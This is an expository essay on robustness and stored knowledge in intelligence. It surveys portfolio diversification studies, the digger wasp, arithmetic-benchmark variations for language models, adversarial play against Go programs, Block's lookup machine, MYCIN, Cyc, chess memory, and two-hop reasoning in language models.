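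Renaming the parts of a problem can also make it harder for people. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people versions of the Tower of Hanoi with the same structure but different stories, such as monsters passing globes to one another. Some versions took 16 times as long as others. A drop in performance after renaming therefore doesn't prove that a solver is only matching patterns, unless the same is true of people. The study supports the weaker conclusion that familiar meanings make the rules easier to keep in mind, which leaves more attention for planning.

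People can also find the procedure for themselves. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Simon published a study of one person who solved the five-disk puzzle several times in about an hour and a half. She began by searching and ended with a version of the general solution. Researchers can't make a similar observation of a language model whose training data included the solution many times.

Comparing how people and models carry out the procedure is harder. With real disks and a known rule, a patient person could make 255 moves in about ten minutes, because the disks show the current position. Few people could recite the same moves with their eyes shut. Apple's models had no disks to look at but could write down the position as often as they liked, so their situation was somewhere between these two.

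## Tests of robustness under uncertainty

Researchers have tested robustness by renaming the blocks in a planning puzzle, which changes only one feature of the task. They have also tried investment methods on new data, moved a wasp's prey, changed the numbers in school arithmetic and given Go programs unusual opponents. In most of these tests, success in familiar conditions was a poor predictor of success in changed ones. But sometimes a crude rule that involves no learning or planning held up best, so robustness alone doesn't prove intelligence.

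### Three measures

An examiner can measure robustness by an agent's average success across the changed conditions, its success in the worst of them, or the drop from its success in familiar conditions. The invented figures below give the percentage of parcels that each of four robots delivers. All four are used to dry weather and clear roads.

| Robot | Familiar conditions | Rain | Roadworks | Snow | Average when changed | Worst case | Drop |
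|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 95 | 95 | 95 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 15 |

C's performance doesn't drop, but only because it is bad in all conditions, so a drop means little without the level it starts from. D beats B on average but does worse in snow, so a firm in Lisbon should buy D, while one in northern Norway might prefer B.

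The choice between A and B depends on how often conditions change. If a share p of deliveries takes place in changed conditions, and the three kinds of change are equally common, A's overall success rate is (95 − 75p)% and B's is (80 − 5p)%. The two rates are equal when p is 15/70, or about 21%. If 10% of deliveries are affected, A succeeds 87.5% of the time and B 79.5%. If 40% are affected, A succeeds 65% of the time and B 78%.

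This calculation doesn't show whether the real share is above 21%. Thórisson argues that the physical world constantly presents something new, but he also says that novelty is a matter of degree and today's situations may resemble yesterday's in many ways. If every small difference counts as a change, nearly all cases are altered, but most of the drops will be tiny. If only snow counts, altered cases are rare and the drops are large. An examiner therefore has to specify which changes count before either number means anything.

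Small drops in reliability matter more in long tasks, as the Tower of Hanoi showed. Over 50 steps, 99% reliability per step gives about a 61% chance of no mistakes, while 95% gives about 8%. A change in conditions that lowers reliability by four percentage points per step can therefore lower the chance of a flawless run by about 53 points.

That arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the task. But an agent can sometimes notice and repair its mistakes, and over a long task this can be as valuable as not making them. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of its steps end badly, and its chance of finishing is back to 61%.

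### Risk and uncertainty

Economists distinguish risk, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known, from uncertainty, where the odds are unknown too. They credit this distinction to Frank Knight's work of 1921. A roulette player faces risk, while someone opening the first restaurant in a new town faces uncertainty.

Under risk, an agent can work out which option is best on average. The delivery firm, for example, could use weather records to choose between B and D. Under uncertainty, an agent has no reliable probabilities for calculating that average. One cautious policy is to pick the option with the best worst case, which here is B. Another is to use a simple rule that doesn't depend on doubtful estimates.

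### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

The best-known test of such a rule comes from finance. In 1952, Harry Markowitz showed how an investor who cares only about the average return and its variance should divide money among risky assets. His method requires the expected return of each asset, how much each return varies, and how the returns move together. For 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 350 numbers from past prices. The alternative is to put an equal share into each asset, which requires no estimates.

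DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared investing equal shares in each asset with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of market data. Several of the methods were designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors. None was consistently better than equal shares.

The working paper that preceded it, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), describes the procedure. Each month, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the data sets.

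| Assets | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method on new months | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock markets | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, plus four market factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

When Markowitz's method is tested on the same months used to choose its portfolio, it gets the best possible result by this measure and easily beats equal shares. On new months, it does worse than equal shares in all three cases.

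DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure with two assets. Each returns 8% a year on average, with the same variability, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. Suppose an investor overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, at 9%. The optimal weights are then proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8, which is 1.08, and 8 − 0.99 × 9, which is −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 635% and −535%. An investor with £100 would borrow and sell £535 of the second asset to buy £635 of the first.

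More data would reduce such errors, but investors typically use only five or ten years of it. For portfolios resembling the US stock market, the researchers calculated that Markowitz's method needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

Preparing for the worst case doesn't seem to solve the problem. In one method, investors who are averse to uncertainty in Knight's sense consider a range of possible estimates and plan for the least favourable. The resulting portfolio is a blend of Markowitz's and the minimum-variance portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues didn't report its results separately because both of those portfolios had done poorly.

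### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give a more general explanation of why simple rules can win. They use a standard result in statistics, which splits the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, taken over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictable variation in the data, which no method can remove.

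Suppose a café serves 20 lunches a day on average, with a day-to-day variance of 36. One owner always plans for 18. Her bias is 2, which adds 4 to her expected squared error, and her variance is zero. Another owner plans for the average of the days he has recorded. He has no bias, but his variance is 36 divided by the number of days. After four days his variance is 9, so the first owner's plans are better. After nine days the two are equally good, and after 36 days his variance is only 1. The day-to-day variation in lunches adds 36 to both errors, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

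Equal division resembles the first owner's rule. It is usually somewhat wrong, but it doesn't change with random variation in the data. Markowitz's method has far more numbers to estimate than the second owner does, so it needs far longer to match equal division.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same point with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days. The flexible curves had followed random variation in the sample as well as the seasonal pattern.

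They also describe a rule called take-the-best, which predicts, for example, which of two cities is larger. It checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. It stops at the first clue that favours one city and ignores the rest. In 20 studies of such comparisons, take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues on average, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, used 7.7. Regression matched the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. Before hearing the result, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

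### When the simple rule loses

Which decision rule wins depends on the environment and on how much data there is, so Gigerenzer and Brighton don't claim that less information is always better. They built one artificial environment in which take-the-best lost to a version that also considers how the clues depend on one another. In a second environment, take-the-best won.

The investment results also have exceptions. DeMiguel and colleagues expected optimising to outperform equal shares when the data cover a long period, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal one. They said they were using equal shares as a benchmark, not recommending them.

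Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute optimisation's poor results in earlier studies to the short samples used to estimate returns, which often imply implausible expectations. They report that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the estimates come from longer periods. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that investors with even modest forecasting skill gain substantially from optimising. By contrast, Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that the usual estimated strategies fall short of the best possible Sharpe ratio when there are many assets relative to the data.

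Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original test with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again, no strategy beat equal shares on every data set, though more strategies did so on some data sets than in the original test. For example, one method that combines past returns with a theory of how markets set prices had a Sharpe ratio of 0.34 on industry portfolios, compared with 0.22 for equal shares. On a set of only three portfolios, its ratio was −0.04, compared with 0.15 for equal shares.

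These results complicate the link between robustness and intelligence. Equal division reaches the investor's goal fairly well in many markets, but it doesn't reason or learn. Under the longer definition, its success doesn't count as intelligence any more than a tardigrade's survival does. The investor herself may be showing intelligence, however. If she divides her money equally because she has worked out how little she can learn from ten years of prices, she is reasoning about the limits of her own knowledge. If she later switches to optimising because she has found better data, she is also coping with change, which the rule can't do.

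### The digger wasp

For decades, writers on the mind have used a digger wasp as an example of an agent that looks intelligent until conditions change. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never changed her routine.

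*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this account spread. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told it in a 1963 book on the brain, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name, for mindless behaviour that seems intelligent. But one of the books Wooldridge cited goes on to describe an American wasp that did change her routine, and he left that result out.

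The original observer, the French naturalist Henri Fabre, had also reported mixed results in 1879. Wasps in one colony repeated the routine for as long as he kept testing them. Those in a second colony stopped repeating it after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. A third colony behaved like the first. Fabre treated the wasps that broke the routine as exceptions, which suited his view that instinct is fixed.

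Later tests varied just as much:

| Observers | Result |
|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One wasp repeated her routine four times on the first day of tests and seven times on the last before she changed it |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | Up to 20 repetitions before the wasps escaped |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | No more than three or four repetitions in a different species |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the routine all 15 times and 10 broke out of it |

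Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. So the famous behaviour is real, but it was far from universal even within one species.

Repeating the routine may also be less foolish than it looks. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they can't leave it out. Brockmann thought that re-entering the nest was almost certainly an adaptive response to prey that can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Prey also goes missing from the entrance for natural reasons, and the wasp can deal with that by repeating the routine, with little extra effort. The routine fails only when something moves the cricket every time, which is rare outside experiments. The wasp's routine may resemble delivery robot A in a place where it hardly ever snows.

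The cricket test also covers only one kind of change. Baerends found that his wasps looked after several nests at once. A wasp would inspect a nest, then bring more or fewer caterpillars depending on the size of the larva and the food left, even if she didn't return until the next day. An examiner who tried only the cricket test would miss this flexibility.

### School arithmetic with altered details

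Experimenters can test a language model on thousands of variations of a question. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from a popular benchmark of school arithmetic into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. This made 50 tests of 100 questions, and each question required the same reasoning in every test.

This design provides all three measures of robustness: the average over the 50 tests, the score on the worst of them, and the drop from the original questions. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The researchers suggested that some of the original questions were in the models' training data. The drop was noticeable for several small models but negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than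 changing the names did.

One small model's best and worst test scores differed by over 12 points, and another's by about 15. Gaps this size, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking, could come from chance. If a model had an 80% chance of getting any question right, whatever the names and numbers, its scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically span about 18 points.

Every model scored lower on longer questions. One question asks for the cost of a phone call whose price per minute falls after ten minutes. A harder version adds a second price cut, and the hardest adds a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell faster as the researchers added conditions. If the error rate per step were constant, each extra step would reduce accuracy slightly less than the one before, so the models probably made errors more often on the added steps.

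Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy more than any other change. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this reduced one model's accuracy by more than 65%, and even the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell considerably. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail usually didn't help.

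Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. The kiwi results fit this explanation, since "but five of them" usually calls for subtraction in school problems. However, the researchers didn't give the questions to children, who also learn to expect every number in a problem to matter. GPT-4o's score also barely changed when only names and numbers were different, which fits poorly with the conclusion.

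These models are now old, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop on the renamed planning problems suggests that newer models are less affected by new names. But new names were the mildest change in the arithmetic tests, and a model that handles them can still make mistakes when a problem includes an irrelevant number.

### Go programs and hostile opponents

Go programs have been better than any human player for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to exploit KataGo, one of the best. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

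The attacking program won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. The games used the standard board and rules, so only the opponent's style was unusual.

KataGo's average record was therefore much better than its worst case. For most purposes, a rare weakness is acceptable, because if only one opponent in a thousand plays in the damaging way, KataGo still wins nearly all its games. But an opponent who knows about the weakness will use it in every game, which raises the share of altered cases from almost nothing to 100%. The break-even calculation for the robots assumed that the weather doesn't depend on which robot a firm buys. The worst case matters much more against an opponent, because the opponent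 is looking for it.

Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. Training against some examples of the problem did not enable the program to handle all of them.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

An agent that copes badly with change can still avoid much of the damage if it recognises when conditions have changed. Suppose the delivery robots have 200 parcels to deliver, 60 of them in rain, roadworks or snow. Robot A delivers 145 and loses 55, while Robot B, which is much more robust, delivers 157 and loses 43. If A could recognise changed conditions and leave those 60 parcels to a human driver, it would deliver 133 and lose only 7. Even if it recognised only two-thirds of the changed cases, it would lose 23, far fewer than B.

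This ability differs from robustness as the three measures define it. A hands over more of the work than B does, so a firm without spare drivers would gain little. But the ability is valuable where a wrong action does more harm than a delay, as in medicine.

Many tests can't detect whether an agent knows how reliable its answers are. If an examiner counts only right answers, a blank and a mistake both score zero, so it is always best to guess. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a blank scores zero and a mistake loses one point. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a mistake loses three points, the chance has to be above 75%. These penalties reward an agent for judging its reliability accurately. In the kiwi example, both models subtracted the five small kiwis without expressing any doubt, and a count of right answers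 would not have rewarded them for expressing it.

### Is robustness a skill?

Robustness is a property of particular skills. A robust driver copes with fog and a robust Go player copes with strange openings, but nobody can practise being robust as a separate activity. A sceptic could object to the definition of intelligence on these grounds, but the objection fails because robustness in that definition is a quality of an agent's results, not an activity.

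The more serious version of the objection is that robustness in one skill might not predict robustness in another. Researchers could test this the way Spearman studied test scores, by giving many agents a varied set of tasks, changing the conditions in each, and checking whether the agents whose scores drop little on some tasks also drop little on the others. They would have to compare agents with similar scores in familiar conditions, because an agent that starts with a low score, like robot C, can't drop much.

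The result would probably depend on how the agents became robust. One way is to practise the changes in advance. A robot that has driven through a thousand snowstorms handles snow well, but this needn't help it with a flood. Expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supply, had a reputation for being brittle in this way. This kind of robustness belongs to a single skill, and a developer can increase it by adding more examples.

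The other way is to work out what to do when a change comes. Thórisson regards this as central to Pei Wang's definition of intelligence. On his reading, people do many things by routine but count as intelligent because they can also work out what knowledge they lack and produce it. One of Teschner's wasps may have done something similar on a small scale. The wasp's burrow was on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar fast enough while she turned round. The seventh time, she gripped its middle instead of its front end, dragged it to a point above the entrance and held it there with her legs as she turned.

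The three measures can't distinguish between these two routes. Robot B's 70% in snow might come from long practice or from good judgment on the day. To find out which, an examiner would have to test it in conditions that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

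## Studies of stored knowledge in experts and expert systems

An agent that recalls an answer and one that works it out can look the same from outside. To separate the two, a philosopher imagined a machine that only looks things up, engineers built programs that depend on large stores of rules, and psychologists studied what chess masters remember. This work partly supports the claim that working with knowledge matters more than the amount stored. No agent can store enough answers to do without reasoning, but people and programs that know too little about a subject do badly at it however well they reason.

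### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers first write down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks one of the conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge replies, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

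The table would be enormous even for a short exchange. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible sequences of 20 words. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so each atom would have to store ten billion entries. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but the table would still be enormous without them. Block supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test needs 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated the number of entries at about 10^17,500.

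Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems brilliant until someone notices the method. But Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even if people designed it, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents produced her.

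Critics could object that nobody could build the table. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and that a single conceivable exception refutes it. Someone could amend the definition to require a method that avoids an explosive growth in search, as Newell and Simon's account of intelligence suggests. Block answers that anyone who makes this amendment accepts his main point, that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The longer definition of intelligence also implies this, because it lists reasoning and planning as means.

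McDermott questions the comparison with a toaster. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, a second program could in principle convert it into a table, much as programmers speed up software by storing the results of calculations. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original model with mental states should credit the converted version too. Block could answer that the thinking took place during the conversion. Intelligence would then depend on the machine's history as well as its present workings, and two identical tables could differ in intelligence.

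The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine fails in its linguistic behaviour rather than in its inner processes. Block had considered one such failing, that the machine would know nothing about recent events, and replied that an intelligent castaway wouldn't either.

The table can replace reasoning for its hour only because the programmers have anticipated everything that could happen in that time. Any smaller table leaves out some cases, and an agent that meets one needs another way to find an answer. In arithmetic, for example, a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would need 10^20 entries, but a child who knows the 100 sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can work out any of them. The rule makes nearly all of those entries unnecessary, but a child can't use it without knowing single-digit sums such as 7 + 8 = 15.

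### Knowledge as the source of power

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, defended nearly the opposite view. Early AI researchers had mostly looked for general methods of reasoning. Feigenbaum and his colleagues instead built Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data, and concluded that it succeeded because it contained a lot of knowledge about chemistry.

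Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, give the example of a program that had to find every possible structure for a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. Each additional source of knowledge left fewer candidate structures.

| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
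| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

The first principles removed only a sixth of the remaining candidates, while the specialised rules in the last row removed all but one. With one candidate left, a faster or cleverer search could not have narrowed the list further. But stored knowledge did not produce all of this narrowing, because the rules in the last row also needed a further measurement of the sample.

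Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the general conclusion that a system performs a complex task well primarily because of what it knows about that task. They called this the Knowledge Principle. They regarded knowledge as the saved result of earlier searches. For example, everyone can benefit from what was learned by flying a kite in a thunderstorm without repeating the experiment. They also suggested that intelligence needs no undiscovered method of reasoning, because deduction, induction and analogy were already well enough understood, and a strategy for choosing among them is itself knowledge.

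### MYCIN's rules and its test against physicians

The best-known test of this view was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford gave it several hundred if-then rules from specialists. One rule was that if an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a violet stain), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

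MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To decide on a treatment, it had to identify the organism, so it looked for rules that could identify it and then tried to establish whether their conditions were met. According to lecture notes from the University of Hong Kong, it asked the doctor a question only when it couldn't deduce the answer.

The strengths, called certainty factors, ran from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the doctor is sure of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the chains (0.9) and a little less sure of the shape (0.8). MYCIN took the lowest of the three and multiplied it by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If another rule supported the same conclusion at 0.4, that rule closed 40% of the remaining gap to certainty:

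0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.74

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because, according to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, the judges knew which recommendations came from the computer and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test, reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). MYCIN and nine human prescribers each recommended treatment for ten cases of meningitis, and eight outside experts judged the recommendations without knowing their source.

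Experts rated the treatment choices of MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing infections and recommending antibiotics, acceptable 65% of the time. Five Stanford specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. A lecture in the University of St Andrews' *Case Study* gives scores of 60% for a postdoctoral fellow in the field, 45% for a resident (a doctor in training) and 30% for a medical student.

MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings out of 80 than the best specialist, so the test shows only that it matched the specialists. The student's score is stronger evidence for Feigenbaum's view. The student could presumably reason at least as flexibly as MYCIN, which could do little except chain rules together, but MYCIN received more than twice as many favourable ratings because it knew more about meningitis.

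### Brittleness

The ten cases all came from an area that MYCIN's rules covered. Outside such an area, expert systems often failed badly. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used the word "brittleness" for large programs' failures on problems their builders didn't foresee. Lenat and Feigenbaum's example is a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. The program may have excellent rules about spots, but it has no rule saying that only living things get diseases.

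A rule can also fail within its own area if the system lacks the reason for it. One MYCIN rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently discolour growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to accept stained teeth if no other drug will save the child's life, but a program with only the rule can't make that judgement. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes such rules as condensed forms of underlying models of disease, and argues that spelling out those models would make a system easier to understand and modify.

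People also get worse at the edge of what they know, but usually more gradually than expert systems do. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit. She can draw on general electronics, look for breaks as she would look for leaks in a pipe, turn the device off and on, or remember the last time her car wouldn't start. They propose that acting intelligently in unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or finding an analogy in a distant subject. They call this the Breadth Hypothesis and acknowledge that they have less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

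The Breadth Hypothesis qualifies the Knowledge Principle. The engineer's memories of her car don't contain the solution to the circuit, so she has to see what the two faults have in common. Lenat and Feigenbaum still thought programs mainly lacked a large enough store of general knowledge to generalise from.

### What became of Cyc

In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to build a store of the common sense that writers assume their readers have, such as that water flows downhill and that people live only once. Understanding even simple sentences can require such facts. For example, readers need to know the sizes of things to tell that "pen" means a writing tool in "the ink is in the pen" but an animal enclosure in "the box is in the pen". Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that readers share between several hundred thousand and a few million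 of these facts.

Lenat expected that after people had entered facts by hand for about a decade, Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading, but this didn't happen. By the late 2010s, the database held more than 20 million statements and had taken over 1,000 person-years of work. The company Cycorp sold the system for specialised uses, but people still wrote much of its knowledge. By the time Lenat died in 2023, language models had learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text.

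Comparing Cyc with language models can't settle whether knowledge or learning matters more, because the two differ in how much they know, how they acquired it and how they use it. Someone who shares Feigenbaum's view can say that language models succeeded because they absorbed far more knowledge than Cyc's staff could type. An opponent can say that more than 20 million statements didn't make Cyc generally capable, and that the decisive advance was a better way of learning.

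### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud about a position. The best players didn't look much further ahead than weaker ones, but they chose better moves and were far better at reconstructing a position after seeing it for a few seconds.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether chess masters' recall of positions reflected a better memory in general. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master correctly replaced around 16 of about 25 pieces at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When they scattered the pieces at random, all three players replaced only a few, and the master lost his advantage.

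The players put pieces down in bursts separated by pauses. Pieces in the same burst tended to be close together, defend one another or share a colour. Chase and Simon concluded that players remember groups of pieces, called chunks, as single units. A king, a rook and three pawns in a familiar castled position are five separate pieces to a beginner but one chunk to a master. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns, roughly the number of words a good reader recognises.

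In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon combined about a dozen studies and found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better. A study with one master could easily miss such a small effect. Chunking predicts this effect because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will find more of them.

In 1998, Gobet and Simon repeated Chase and Simon's chess experiment on a computer and found that masters' chunks were substantially larger than the original study had suggested. One possible reason is that the original players used real pieces and had to pause after putting down all they could hold in their hand. Gobet and Simon also proposed that masters know larger patterns with gaps, which they fill in to suit the position.

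#### Where the skill lies

Chunking implies that much of a master's skill lies in stored knowledge of chess rather than in a better memory or in calculating many more moves, which supports Feigenbaum. A 2016 analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues also supports him. It combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, which means that differences in fluid reasoning account for about 6% of the differences in chess skill. The share might be larger if the studies had included more people who tried chess and gave up.

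A chess master's store of patterns is very different from Block's table. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, so a master can't look up the whole board. The patterns are parts of positions that recur in new combinations, much as a traveller who knows the grammar can combine 800 words into new sentences. The master uses the patterns to find promising moves, but then has to check them.

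Researchers disagree about how much looking ahead matters in expert chess. Gobet and Simon pointed out that Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his usual strength when he faced a team of masters at once and had far less time for each move. They inferred that he relied mainly on recognising patterns. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst replied in 2003 that grandmasters make more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, which suggests that looking ahead still prevents many errors.

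In a chess variant called Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, so memorised openings are nearly useless. The official world champions of 2019 and 2022, Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura, were already among the best players of ordinary chess. Their skill survived this moderate change, although many of the patterns they knew still applied once the game was under way. When pieces are scattered randomly, far fewer patterns apply, and a master's memory for the position is almost ordinary.

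### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence from achievement and expertise. They use "intelligence" only for the capacity to reach goals that are new to the agent. Achievement is what someone has attained in a particular subject through teaching or practice, such as a pass in a law exam. Expertise is mastery of a large, organised body of knowledge after long experience. Intelligence helps people gain the other two, but intelligence scores share less than half their variation with academic achievement scores.

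Practice can greatly raise a person's score on a memory test without improving the underlying ability. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice. One of them later reached 106. In another study, people who trained on digits got no better at remembering letters, and people who trained on written digits didn't improve on spoken ones.

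Practice has a smaller effect of the same kind on reasoning tests. People who took a 36-question version of Raven's matrices three times, about 45 days apart, answered roughly two more questions correctly with each retake. Later studies attributed such gains to familiarity with the format and better test-taking strategies rather than better reasoning.

In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai judged that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise in some areas, but that the evidence of intelligence was questionable, mainly because developers trained the systems on the kinds of questions used to test them. Developers of systems for solving Raven's puzzles had complained that the standard test's 60 items were too few for training.

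That verdict was reasonable at the time but now needs revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the renamed planning problems, even in domains it didn't recognise, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. Neither could have done so by recalling the answers. But the reason for the verdict still holds, because outsiders still can't tell how much of each score comes from practice on similar problems.

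Their boundary between intelligence and stored knowledge is also less sharp than their definition implies. The model of human intelligence they recommend includes four abilities that consist of acquired knowledge, and they use a vocabulary question to illustrate proper scoring. Nobody can work out what "ambiguous" means without having encountered it or a related word before. If a vocabulary test measures intelligence in people, some stored knowledge must count as intelligence, or at least indicate how well someone learned in the past.

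### Recall and reasoning in language models

Language models let researchers compare agents that know a lot with agents that reason well. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it published results for that model and for o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions about obscure facts | 62.5% | 15.0% |
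| Competition mathematics | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 71.4% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.5 recalled about four times as many facts as the other model but solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems. The gap was much smaller in science, where questions usually require both facts and reasoning. These results fit the division between knowledge and reasoning that Zhou and colleagues found. Newer models have since overtaken both models.

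Other experiments test whether a model can combine facts it has stored separately. Suppose a model learns from one document that Mara is married to Tobin, and from another that Tobin was born in Leeds. The experimenters then ask where Mara's husband was born. If the people are fictional, the answer can't have appeared in the model's earlier training data.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and asked them questions that required combining two facts. The models could answer when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance if they had learned the two facts from separate documents, but sometimes succeeded if both facts were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one that they already knew well.

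This is fairly direct evidence that having knowledge is different from being able to use it. The models had stored everything they needed, and adding more facts of the same kind would not have helped. They did better when they had a way to bring up the first fact so that it could lead to the second.

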